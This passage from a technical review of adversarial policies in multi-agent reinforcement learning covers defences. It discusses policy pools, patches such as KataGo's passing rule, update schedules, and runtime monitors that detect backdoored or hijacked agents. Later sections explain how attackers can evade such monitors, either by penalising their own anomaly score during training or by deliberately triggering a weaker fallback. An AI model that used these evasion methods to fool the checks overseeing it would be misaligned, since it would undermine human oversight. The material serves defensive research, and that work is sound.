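Extra agents alone do not explain these results. In the battle with eight marines a side, adversaries trained with a conventional reward lowered the victim's success rate by about 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the new method. On the motorway, the drops were 25 and 90 per cent. The difference was smaller at the junction, at 30 and 45 per cent, and disappeared in another StarCraft battle, where both rewards led to a drop of about 90 per cent.

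The paper also reports that none of the existing countermeasures it tested, including a single round of adversarial retraining, stopped the attack. One round is a weak form of this defence, so the result does not show that longer retraining would fail. But in Go, nine rounds did not protect KataGo from new attackers, which gives little reason for optimism.

PATROL's guarantee does not apply here because it covers only changes in one opponent's behaviour, with everything else held fixed. In a two-player model of a StarCraft battle, a neutral soldier is part of the transition rule $T$, like the terrain. An attacker who takes control of that soldier changes $T$, so the victim may have trained towards the equilibrium of a different game. A team of victims that act separately also makes the game one with more than two players, a case that Guo and colleagues leave to future work.

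A developer could restore the two-player form by treating all the victims as one player and everyone else as a single hostile opponent. The minimax inequality would hold again, but the guaranteed score might be too low to be useful. If every other driver on a motorway is trying to stop a car from reaching its exit, even the best policy may not get it there. The developer therefore has to decide which surrounding agents an attacker could plausibly control, and the guarantee protects the victim only against those agents.

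## Policy pools, updates and patches after release

A developer who cannot train a policy without weaknesses can still change which policy an attacker faces. One option is to prepare several policies and draw one for each game. Others are to replace the policies from time to time or add a hand-written rule that blocks a known mistake. One such rule, about passing in Go, completely stopped the attack that prompted it. But an attacker can also train against a pool or an updated policy, so these measures need to be tested against adaptive attacks, like any other defence.

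### A pool is one random policy

Suppose a pool contains policies $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_K$, and the developer draws $\nu_i$ with probability $w_i$ before each game. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes the same construction in algorithms that search for equilibria, where a player samples one policy at the start and follows it until the game ends. Against such a pool, which we can write as $\bar\nu$, an adversary's average score is

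$$V(\alpha,\bar\nu) = \sum_i w_i V(\alpha,\nu_i).$$

As long as the odds $w_i$ stay constant, the pool is itself a fixed policy that begins each game with a random draw. The attacker can train against it by ordinary victim-play, though the results of single games will be noisier. The pool's exploitability satisfies

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\bar\nu) = \max_\alpha \sum_i w_i V(\alpha,\nu_i) - V^* \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Expl}(\nu_i).$$

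On the left, a single adversary has to do well against the whole pool, while on the right each member faces its own best response. The pool protects the victim only as far as its members' best responses differ. If one adversary is a best response to every member, the pool is exactly as exploitable as its average member.

Suppose a developer has three rock-paper-scissors players. A chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and C with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each loses an average of 0.4 points a round to its best response. The table shows the results when the developer picks one of them at random, with equal odds, before every round.

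| Pool | Overall odds of rock, paper, scissors | Best attack | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Paper | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Paper | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 1/3 each | None | 0 |

An attacker trained only against A will always play paper. Paper earns 0.4 a round against A, breaks even against B and loses 0.4 against C, so on average it gains nothing against the full pool. Each player is highly exploitable, but the pool is unexploitable because their weaknesses cancel out. A pool of three copies of A would still lose 0.4 a round to paper, because all three would have the same weakness.

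### Secrecy and switching time

The full pool avoids losses only if the attacker cannot tell which member it is facing. Otherwise, the attacker can play paper against A, scissors against B and rock against C, and earn 0.4 every round.

How long each member stays in play matters because the attacker needs time to identify it. Suppose the attacker knows all three players and when each draw takes place, but has to infer which player was drawn from the victim's moves. If the victim opens with rock, A becomes three times as likely as B or C, and paper then earns an average of 0.16 in the next round. The attacker becomes more certain the longer the same player stays.

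| Rounds between draws | Attacker's average gain per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| No further draws | Approaches 0.4 |

A pool that switches once a month therefore gives the attacker plenty of time to recognise the current member, while one that draws a member at random for every game may give very little. Even a single game may be long enough if it has hundreds of moves. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) proposes a way to detect during play when an opponent has switched to another policy from a known set. It keeps a running estimate of how badly the assumed policy predicts the opponent's actions, using only those actions. The method is meant to help an agent respond to changing opponents, but an attacker could also use it to detect when the defender switches policies.

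Diversity in a policy pool can make it harder to hide which member is playing, because members with very different weaknesses are likely to play differently. Near-identical members are hard to tell apart, but the attacker has little reason to try, since the same attack probably works on all of them.

A robot that switches policies in mid-stride, rather than between games, may reach a position that neither policy can handle. Well-timed switches can also help. *Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person fleeing a monster through a small maze. Two of the person's policies are useful but lead into danger if followed all the way, and switching from one to the other at the right point lets the person escape. The bound on a pool's exploitability applies only when one policy is drawn and kept for the whole game, so a developer would have to test policies that switch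 midway as new policies.

### A test with three teams of predators

Ma and colleagues tested pools in their pursuit games. For each combination of team sizes, they had trained three teams of predators that differed only in random seed, so access to a third of the pool would mean access to one team. The attacker controlled one, two or three prey against three predators, under ten restrictions on its view, which gives thirty conditions. Ma and colleagues report the change in the attack's effectiveness on a scale where −100 per cent means the attack failed completely. The averages below are calculated from their results.

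| Restriction on the attacker's view | Conditions | Average change, access to all policies | Average change, access to a third | Range, access to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss | 15 | 0.0% | −6.9% | −25.8% to +9.7% |
| Limited range | 12 | −0.1% | −17.8% | −43.4% to +0.3% |
| Hidden region | 3 | −0.1% | −21.1% | −37.4% to −8.0% |

The attack lost almost no effectiveness when it had access to every policy, and no condition changed by more than 0.3 per cent. A catch rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 test episodes, so these changes are too small to show a measurable effect. In terms of the inequality above, one adversary was about as good against the whole pool as separate adversaries would have been against its members.

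When the attacker had access to a third of the policies, the change in the attack's effectiveness ranged from −43.39 to +9.68 per cent and averaged about −12.7 per cent. The attack lost more than 20 per cent of its effectiveness in seven of the thirty conditions and became slightly stronger in four. An attack trained on part of the pool therefore kept most of its effectiveness against the rest. This may be because the prey usually runs to the edge of the map at top speed, which should work against most teams of slower predators, whatever their seeds.

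The partial-access result also depends on the attacker never training against the remaining policies. A developer can keep a policy secret until it starts playing, but an attacker can then play against it. Keeping a policy secret therefore helps only until the attacker has played against it enough to retrain.

From these results, Ma and colleagues recommend that defenders refresh the pool periodically, make its members more diverse, and vary when they switch policies or how they choose the next one. They tested none of these changes. The pools they tested had little deliberate diversity, so their conclusion that diverse pools are a more practical defence than retraining is a proposal for future work.

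### Making the members different

Different random seeds don't guarantee different weaknesses. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, offer a more useful test of whether a new policy adds anything. In the notation used here, a pool dominates a candidate $\nu_{\text{new}}$ to within $\delta$ if some choice of odds $w_i$ gives

$$-V(\alpha,\nu_{\text{new}}) \le \sum_i w_i\left[-V(\alpha,\nu_i)\right] + \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha.$$

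The developer can then leave the candidate out and lose at most $\delta$ against any attack. The pool of A, B and C dominates a uniformly random rock-paper-scissors player, because an equal mix of the three gets the same results. The condition compares results against attackers, so two policies can look different in ordinary play and still add nothing to a pool that already contains the other. Checking the condition in a large game is difficult because it covers every possible attack.

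Adding a redundant policy can even do harm. If the developer adds a second copy of A to the pool and keeps drawing with equal odds, the overall probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the pool again loses 0.1 a round to paper. The developer could avoid this by drawing each copy of A half as often. *MTDeep* (2017) applies the same principle of choosing the odds to neural networks that classify images. Its defence draws a network at random for each input and sets the odds from the equilibrium of a game between the defender and its users, some hostile and some legitimate. Including the legitimate users matters because a network that resists attack may be less accurate for them.

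Members could also differ by design. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) builds a set of policies for drones by mixing an adversary's commands with the drone's own during training. The drone executes

$$\rho_t = \alpha_{\text{mix}}\,\rho_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha_{\text{mix}})\,\rho_{\text{agent}},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mix}}$ starts at 0.1. Policies trained at different values of $\alpha_{\text{mix}}$ would be ready for different strengths of interference. But this adversary interferes with the drone's own commands, so the resulting variety may not help against an opponent that attacks through ordinary play.

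Results from Go give a rough idea of how much more a varied pool might achieve. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary beat KataGo with 4,096 visits almost every time but rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. If a pool chose among the three programs with equal odds, the adversary would win about 36 per cent of games, based on its win rate against each. That is a much larger drop in win rate than different random seeds produced in the pursuit games. However, the other two programs share KataGo's weakness, so an attacker who trained against the whole pool would probably win much more than 36 per cent of games.

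A pool of successive versions of one program looks less promising. In the nine-round Go experiment, the adversary trained against the last victim also beat every earlier version at 4,096 visits, so pooling them all would not have stopped it.

#### What random selection adds against an informed attacker

*MESA* (2026) compares a fixed defence with a random one outside reinforcement learning, in networks of AI agents that send one another messages. The defender can protect only a few channels. It ranks them by risk, then either always protects the highest-ranked ones or protects a random sample from a short list. Both of the attackers below know the ranking, and the better-informed one also knows about the protection.

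| Defence | Attacks that succeed, attacker knows the ranking | Attacks that succeed, attacker also knows the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect the highest-ranked channels | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Sample from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Sample from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

Sampling from three channels barely helped against the better-informed attacker, because the choice was still too predictable. Sampling from four cut that attacker's success rate by about 10 percentage points, but the defence did 3.6 points worse against the less informed one. The attacks corrupt messages, so these results are not direct evidence about adversarial policies in games. They do show that a random defence can remain partly effective after an attacker adapts, though nearly half the attacks still succeeded.

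### Changing the odds after each game

A developer could also adjust the odds of drawing each policy in the pool according to its past rewards. PROTECTED, a method from Liu, Deng and colleagues, starts with equal odds, draws a policy for each game and records the total reward. It then makes policies with high rewards more likely to be drawn, using a standard algorithm, EXP3, that corrects for how often each policy has played. The policies themselves never change, so the method needs very little computation after release.

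If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, then over $T$ games the victim's expected shortfall per game, compared with the best possible policy for those games, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}} + \text{Gap}.$$

The gap is the most that a policy outside the pool could improve on the best member against any single attack. The square root term measures the score lost while learning which member to use. Over 1,000 games, it is about 11 per cent of the largest possible score with three policies and about 30 per cent with ten. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer to an attack, but finding that answer takes longer.

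Even with this guarantee, the victim will keep losing if every policy in the pool has the same flaw, because it can only learn to choose the one that loses least. Liu, Deng and colleagues also prove that some problems need a relatively large pool to come close to the best result. They report better returns than earlier defences in simulated movement tasks, but their attackers alter the victim's observations, so these results may not carry over to adversarial policies. The learning guarantee does carry over, because the algorithm uses only rewards.

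### Small updates and timely replacements

Continual fine-tuning, where the victim keeps training in small steps during deployment, takes less compute than training several policies, but Ma and colleagues found that it weakened their attack only slightly. They attribute this to the policy changing too little, which leaves the new version with much the same weaknesses as the old.

An update that rarely changes the victim's actions has a limited effect on the old adversary. Suppose it changes the chosen action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then at least a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ of games against that adversary will go exactly as before. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 25 steps, this is about 78 per cent of games. The calculation does not apply exactly to the predators, whose actions are continuous, but a slight change in each movement will often make little difference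 to a chase.

A small change in the right place can still matter a great deal. In Go, one different move can save the ring that the cyclic adversary is trying to capture. Ordinary fine-tuning provides little incentive to learn that move, but training aimed at the flaw can. For example, after KataGo's training games were seeded with cyclic positions, Wang and colleagues' original adversary won 119 of 2,050 games against the May 2023 network, even when that network used no search.

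The attacker then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, which would take about 12 days on 100 graphics processors. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the adversary now built its trap at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. It won nearly half its games at 4,096 visits but only 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. Wang and colleagues note that each gain in win rate took more computation than it had against the original KataGo, so the update did make the attack harder.

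#### How often would a developer have to replace a policy?

Suppose an attacker needs time $\tau$ to train against a new policy, and the developer replaces the policy every $P$ days. If old attacks never work on new policies, the attacker has a working attack for a fraction $1 - \tau/P$ of the time. In the pursuit games with MADDPG, training an attack took 46 minutes, so the developer would have to release a new policy about every hour and a half to keep that fraction to a half. Training each policy took 32 hours. A developer who trained every replacement from scratch would need about 40 times the attacker's computing power to produce new policies as fast as the attacker could break them.

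Preparing a stock of policies in advance would help for a while, but the pool test suggests that attacks carry over between them. Replacing policies monthly or yearly still makes sense for fixing known faults, but it is far too slow to stay ahead of an attacker who trains this quickly.

Attackers can also learn from past versions of a changing defence. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) tests this in power grids, where operators alter the grid's settings to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. For each situation, the method generates five candidate changes, discards infeasible ones, and picks either the highest-valued one or one at random. Random choice kept the changes most varied, even when grid conditions were nearly constant. Yet the grid's checks for false data caught fewer attacks as the attacker collected more past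 measurements. The drop was sharpest for a comparison method that weighs costs against benefits.

### The rule that stopped KataGo passing

A hand-written patch can be more reliable than any of these measures if the developer can describe the mistake exactly. Wang and colleagues' rule against early passing prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own "pass-alive" territory. Stones are pass-alive if the opponent could not capture them even with their owner passing every turn, so once KataGo's only legal moves are inside that territory, passing can no longer change the result.

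If $F(s)$ is the set of moves that a rule forbids in position $s$, the patched policy is

$$\nu'(b \mid s) = \frac{\nu(b \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[b \notin F(s)]}{\sum_{b' \notin F(s)} \nu(b' \mid s)}.$$

Forbidding a move leaves the network's weights unchanged but gives that move probability zero against every opponent, including one trained after the patch. Further training of the adversary could not have revived the passing trick. This guarantee, which seeding KataGo's training games never provided against rings, covers only one kind of mistake.

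The passing adversary never beat the patched KataGo, but the next adversary learned to win with the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues checked that none of its wins came from the passing trick. At 4,096 visits it won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program, almost as many as against the original, so KataGo had the cyclic weakness with or without the patch. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, explains that the researchers patched KataGo partly to force the adversary to learn something more interesting.

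The cyclic trap is much harder to forbid than passing. To enforce a rule against passing, a program only has to compute who owns the remaining territory, which it can do exactly. For a rule against losing rings, it would have to recognise a ring in danger, work out whether the threat is real and choose a move that answers it, and KataGo's network gets those judgements wrong. Forbidding rings altogether would also rule out many good moves. A developer would face a similar problem with the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, since no single joint movement makes it fall over.

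### What it costs to change a live policy

Every change to a policy requires more testing, even one as narrow as the passing rule, which affected one kind of move. The patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The rule probably made KataGo slightly weaker, since the shortfall over all 2,000 games is more than three standard errors, although Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong. A test of 100 games would almost certainly have missed a difference this small.

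Ordinary games can reveal such a loss of strength, but finding a new weakness to adversarial policies requires a new attack. Developers freeze policies partly to avoid repeating their safety checks. Replacing all ten policies in a pool every month would require 120 sets of checks a year. If the system switches between policies during a game, developers also need to test the switches.

Retraining can also make a policy forget what it learned earlier, as happened to Gleave and colleagues' runner. A developer who updates a live policy in response to recent attacks therefore has to keep old opponents in the training games. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse an old attack once the policy has forgotten how to counter it.

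#### When attackers supply the training data

When an agent learns from live games, its opponents influence what it learns. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) describes how an opponent that understands the learning rule may give up reward now to steer the learner towards worse choices later.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the victim begins by choosing uniformly at random and then gives more probability to moves that would have scored higher so far. A common rule of this kind, multiplicative weights, makes the probability of move $b$ proportional to $e^{\eta h(b)}$, where $h(b)$ is the total score that $b$ would have earned in all earlier rounds and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker plays rock, and the victim shifts towards paper. The attacker then plays scissors, which beats paper, and the victim shifts towards rock. Finally, the attacker plays paper,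 which beats rock. All three totals are back at zero, so the attacker can repeat the cycle forever.

With $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker earns about 0.10 points on average every three rounds, or 34 points over 1,000 rounds. The player is exploitable because it learns; a frozen player who chose uniformly would have lost nothing.

In zero-sum games there is a limit to this damage. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, study an attacker who knows the victim's payoffs and its exact learning rule. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the victim has $m$ actions, their results limit the attacker's total gain above the value of the game to

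$$\frac{\log m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}$$

over $T$ rounds. For the example above, this comes to 61 points over 1,000 rounds. The frozen player A would lose 400 to an attacker who always played paper, so learning is still much better than keeping a badly unbalanced policy. Choosing a smaller $\eta$ for longer contests makes the loss per round approach zero, but the victim then also takes longer to correct a weakness.

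The limit disappears in games that are not zero-sum. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that in some of these games, an opponent can keep earning more in every round from a common type of learner than it could from a player who best-responds to its announced strategy. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* shows that finding the most profitable plan can be computationally hard, even in games that are close to zero-sum in a technical sense. This gives a victim limited protection, because an attacker can use any profitable plan, even if it is not the best one.

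These theorems concern small repeated games and simple learning rules, and a neural network that trains on live play has no comparable guarantee. A developer can reduce the risk by collecting games first and choosing what to train on, as KataGo's developers did when they added positions from reported attacks to its self-play training. Attackers still influence which positions the developers notice, but they do not play the training games. This approach is slower than training on live play, and the deployed policy remains fixed and open to attack until the developers update it.

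## Recognising an attack during play

A developer can leave the deployed policy unchanged and add a monitor that watches each game and triggers a response when something looks abnormal. The monitor may examine the opponent's behaviour, the victim's actions or the activity inside the victim's network. It could detect even new attacks, provided they look different from ordinary play. But an attacker can train against the monitor too, and detecting an attack only helps if the victim has a better way to respond.

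### Unusual activity in the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries push the humanoid victims' networks into unusual states. At each timestep, the outputs of a victim's two 64-unit layers form a list $h$ of 128 numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded 20,000 timesteps of a victim playing a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters:

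$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the data in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ is the cluster's centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its shape. They then recorded the victim's activations against other opponents and calculated their probability under the model. The activations were least probable against the adversary, and only slightly more probable against an opponent taking random actions.

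A developer could turn this into a monitor that raises an alarm whenever $\log p(h_t)$ falls below a threshold. But Gleave and colleagues did their analysis after the games, with thousands of timesteps for each opponent. A monitor has to work from a few steps, and values at single steps can overlap a great deal even when averages over thousands differ clearly.

### Ordinary opponents can look strange too

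A useful monitor must also not raise an alarm when the victim meets a normal opponent for the first time. In most of the games, two other normal opponents produced activations almost as probable as fresh data from the first. But in humanoid *Sumo* their activations were as unusual as the random opponent's, so a threshold that flagged the random opponent would have flagged them too. *You Shall Not Pass* had only one normal blocker, so this check wasn't possible for the runner.

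How much a false alarm costs depends on the response. Suppose an alarm makes the runner ignore the blocker's position, as in the masking experiment. Masking raised its win rate against the adversary by 85 percentage points but lowered it against the normal blocker by 31. If a fraction $q$ of games are attacks, and the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of them but wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of normal games, then the response pays off when

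$$85\,q\,d > 31\,(1-q)\,f.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, attacks must make up more than about 4 per cent of games for the monitor to give a net benefit. If only one game in 1,000 is an attack, the monitor must flag no more than about one normal game in 400. Both figures assume that the alarm comes at the very start of the game and the attacker does not adapt.

### Checking one step at a time

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) describe a monitor that scores each step during play. They built it to detect backdoors, which an attacker plants in an agent before release. A backdoored agent plays normally until it meets a trigger, then switches to behaviour that makes it lose. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels or, in a two-player game, a particular sequence of actions by the opponent.

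The monitor uses the agent's states and actions but does not need its weights. It works in four steps:

1. The developer runs the agent in an environment without triggers and records 20,000 episodes.
2. A recurrent network summarises each step, together with the steps before it, as a list of numbers $h$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, learns to predict the final reward from these summaries.
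3. During a live game, the monitor joins the steps played so far to the endings of recorded episodes, because the model needs complete episodes.
4. It calculates the model's uncertainty about the current step in each of these combined episodes and averages the middle half of the results.

The uncertainty depends on how far $h$ lies from a set of reference points that the model has learned from normal play. With a single reference point $z$, and leaving out a term for the uncertainty about the model itself, it would be

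$$u(h) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h - z \rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale of distance. The score is zero at the reference point and approaches 1 far away from it.

Guo and Huang measured how often the monitor scores a randomly chosen triggered step higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. The monitor averaged 0.859 over four two-player robot games, ranging from 0.766 in a race between ants to 0.896 in *You Shall Not Pass*. The triggered steps all came from the first four steps after the trigger, and the agents in these games typically failed only after at least ten bad steps in a row, so a correct alarm would leave some time to respond.

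False alarms would still be a problem. In a test on the video game Pong with a newer backdoor attack, the monitor caught 75 per cent of triggered steps and flagged about 10 per cent of normal ones. At that rate, a normal episode of 200 steps would set off about 20 false alarms. The developer could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but this would use up the time available to respond.

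#### What this means for ordinary adversarial policies

All the attacks in these tests used backdoored agents, whose way of playing changes abruptly. An adversarial policy exploits a weakness that the victim already has, so the victim's play may not change in this way. A runner collapsing in front of a motionless blocker might still produce steps unlike any in the recordings. KataGo's mistakes around a ring could be harder to spot, since each move may look ordinary by itself. The results show that the approach is worth trying against adversarial policies, but the tests did not measure how often it detects them.

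The theory has a similar limit. Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps score higher on average, but they assume that these steps lie further from the reference points than normal steps do. An attacker who knows about the monitor would try to make that assumption false.

They also tested the monitor against attackers who knew about it and chose losing behaviour for the agent that would score the same as normal play. When the attackers tampered with 20 per cent of the training data, the usual rate, the backdoor did not work. Above 40 per cent it began to work, but the agent became worse at normal play and its scores rose well above normal. This is good evidence that the monitor works against backdoors of that kind. However, the attackers' difficulty was in planting the behaviour during the agent's training, which someone training an adversarial policy does not need to do.

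### A team that estimates what kind of attacker it faces

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, build recognition into the policy. They consider a cooperative team in which an attacker has taken over one member, and the others do not know which member it is or what the attacker wants. The defence requires training a new policy, but after release its parameters stay fixed and it adapts through its estimate of who is attacking.

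BATPAL assumes that each agent has a hidden type, which does not change during an episode. An agent of type 0 tries to maximise the team's reward, one of type 1 tries to minimise it, and the types in between pursue other goals. The agents form beliefs about one another's types from what they observe. BATPAL aims for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best choice at every point in the game given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

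#### Sorting attackers by the damage they do

There are infinitely many types, so Kazari and Dán group attackers by how much they hurt a reference team $\nu_0$ that trained without attacks. Write $U(\alpha,\nu_0)$ for the reference team's expected reward when the hijacked member follows $\alpha$. The severity of the attack is

$$\eta(\alpha) = \frac{U_{\max} - U(\alpha,\nu_0)}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}},$$

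where $U_{\max}$ is the team's reward without an attack and $U_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that any attacker can force. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal levels. In a StarCraft battle with five units on the team, the researchers used 15.3 for $U_{\max}$ and 4 for $U_{\min}$. An attacker that cuts the reward to 8 then has a severity of 0.65, which puts it in the third of four levels.

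The most damaging attacker in each level represents that level. If $z$ stands for the hijacked member and the level, or for no attack, then each agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim b}\left[\min_{\alpha \in \Pi_z} U(\alpha,\nu)\right],$$

where $b$ is its current belief and $\Pi_z$ is the set of attackers of kind $z$. A team that is almost sure nobody has been hijacked can play nearly as it would without any threat, which a team prepared only for the worst attacker cannot do.

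Grouping by severity should also give the team varied opponents to train against, because attackers that do very different amounts of damage must behave differently. Kazari and Dán prove that this difference in behaviour is at least $(1-\gamma)^2/2$ times the squared gap in reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the multiplier only 0.00005, so the support for the method is mainly empirical.

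Each round of training begins by drawing a type at random, and one of the types is no attack. The adversary for that type then learns to hurt the current team, under a penalty that keeps its damage to the reference team within the right level. Meanwhile, a recurrent network is trained to predict the true type from each agent's history. The team's policy takes its estimate as an input and trains alongside it. The team's play can change gradually with the estimate because there is no alarm or threshold.

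#### Results against unfamiliar attackers

Kazari and Dán tested the method in two StarCraft battles and two simpler team games. Three of the attackers were new to every team, and two of these also earned reward for looking normal. The table shows how often each team won the battle with five units.

| Attacker | Team with beliefs | Best of three earlier defences | Undefended team | Team trained against this attacker |
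|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Only minimises the team's reward | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
| Also tries to look normal | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |
| Puts more weight on looking normal | 71% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

The beliefs account for much of the gain. A version of the team trained without them won 33 per cent of games against the first attacker and 30 per cent against the second. Another version, given the true severity level instead of an estimate, also did worse, winning 34 and 42 per cent. Kazari and Dán explain that severity describes how harmful an attack is but not what the attacker does.

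In the larger battle, with ten units, however, a team trained to cope with three hijacked members won no games when the reward-minimising attacker controlled three. The paper does not specify which team the three new attackers had trained against, so it is unclear whether these results test the finished team against attackers adapted to it. In a two-player game, even a normal opponent is hostile, so an adversary may be harder to recognise than a teammate that stops cooperating.

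### Attackers that avoid looking strange

The blocker that lies on the floor is easy to recognise from a single picture, but its training did not discourage it from looking odd. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can be less conspicuous. In their model of partial control, the attacker controls the opponent with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and a small $\epsilon$ keeps the opponent close to normal play. They prove that the resulting change in how often each state occurs, summed over all states, is at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This sum can never exceed 2, so with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.01.

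Their RoboSumo experiments are more informative about larger values. They compared two attackers that won equally often, one constrained and one unconstrained, and the constrained one changed the victim's observations much less. An attacker can therefore reach a given win rate without behaving as oddly as Gleave and colleagues' adversaries did.

Stealthier attackers were less successful. Counting a tie as half a win, attackers scored 0.90 against an undefended victim when $\epsilon$ was 1, 0.78 when it was 0.7 and 0.59 when it was 0.3. A monitor that forced attackers to stay close to normal play could thus limit the damage even if it never detected an attack. But Liu and colleagues measured stealth mainly by the change in states and did not test their attackers against a live detector, so a monitor that analysed sequences of actions might still detect them.

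Kazari and Dán's results also suggest that stealth can make an attack less effective. In the five-unit battle, the undefended team won more often as the attacker put more weight on looking normal. The team with beliefs, however, did worse against the moderately stealthy attacker than against the one that made no effort to hide, both in this battle and in two of the other three test environments. Perhaps the team took longer to recognise the stealthier attacker, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

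An attacker who can calculate the monitor's score $c_t$ at each step can include it in the training objective:

$$\max_\alpha \; V(\alpha,\nu) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for looking unusual. Keeping the score secret makes this harder but does not prevent the attack. If the monitor and the response both follow fixed rules, the whole system is still a fixed policy, so the attacker can use victim-play to learn which behaviour sets off the response.

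### What the victim does after an alarm

PolicyGuard only detects attacks, so Guo and Huang suggest pairing it with a method that cleans up the input, or with a simple response such as a safe default action. The victim could also ignore part of its input, switch to a more cautious policy or hand control to a person.

The attacker may set off the alarm on purpose if the fallback is easier to beat. Suppose the alarm masks the runner's view of the blocker. An adversary could lie on the floor until the alarm goes off, then stand up and block. The masked runner usually loses to a normal blocker, so an adversary that got up in time might do nearly as well as the original adversary. The developer therefore has to run the adaptive attack against the whole system, including the monitor and fallback.

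If a fallback were harder to exploit and just as good in ordinary play, the developer could use it all the time and would not need a monitor. A monitor makes sense when the more robust option is too weak, slow or expensive to use in every game, and human control is the clearest example. In the KataGo game that Wang and colleagues' expert analysed, more than 100 moves passed between the start of the encirclement and the last chance to save the ring. An alarm at any point in that period would have given a club player time to take over and win. But a monitor that relied on KataGo's overconfident estimate of its chances would probably raise the alarm too late.

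A person may not have time to take over from a robot, so the response has to be automatic. A delivery robot can often slow down or stop, but an attacker might want to cause that delay. In *You Shall Not Pass*, stopping does not help because the runner then loses. An alarm that comes too late to save a game can still help the developer block the attacker's account or collect examples for retraining.
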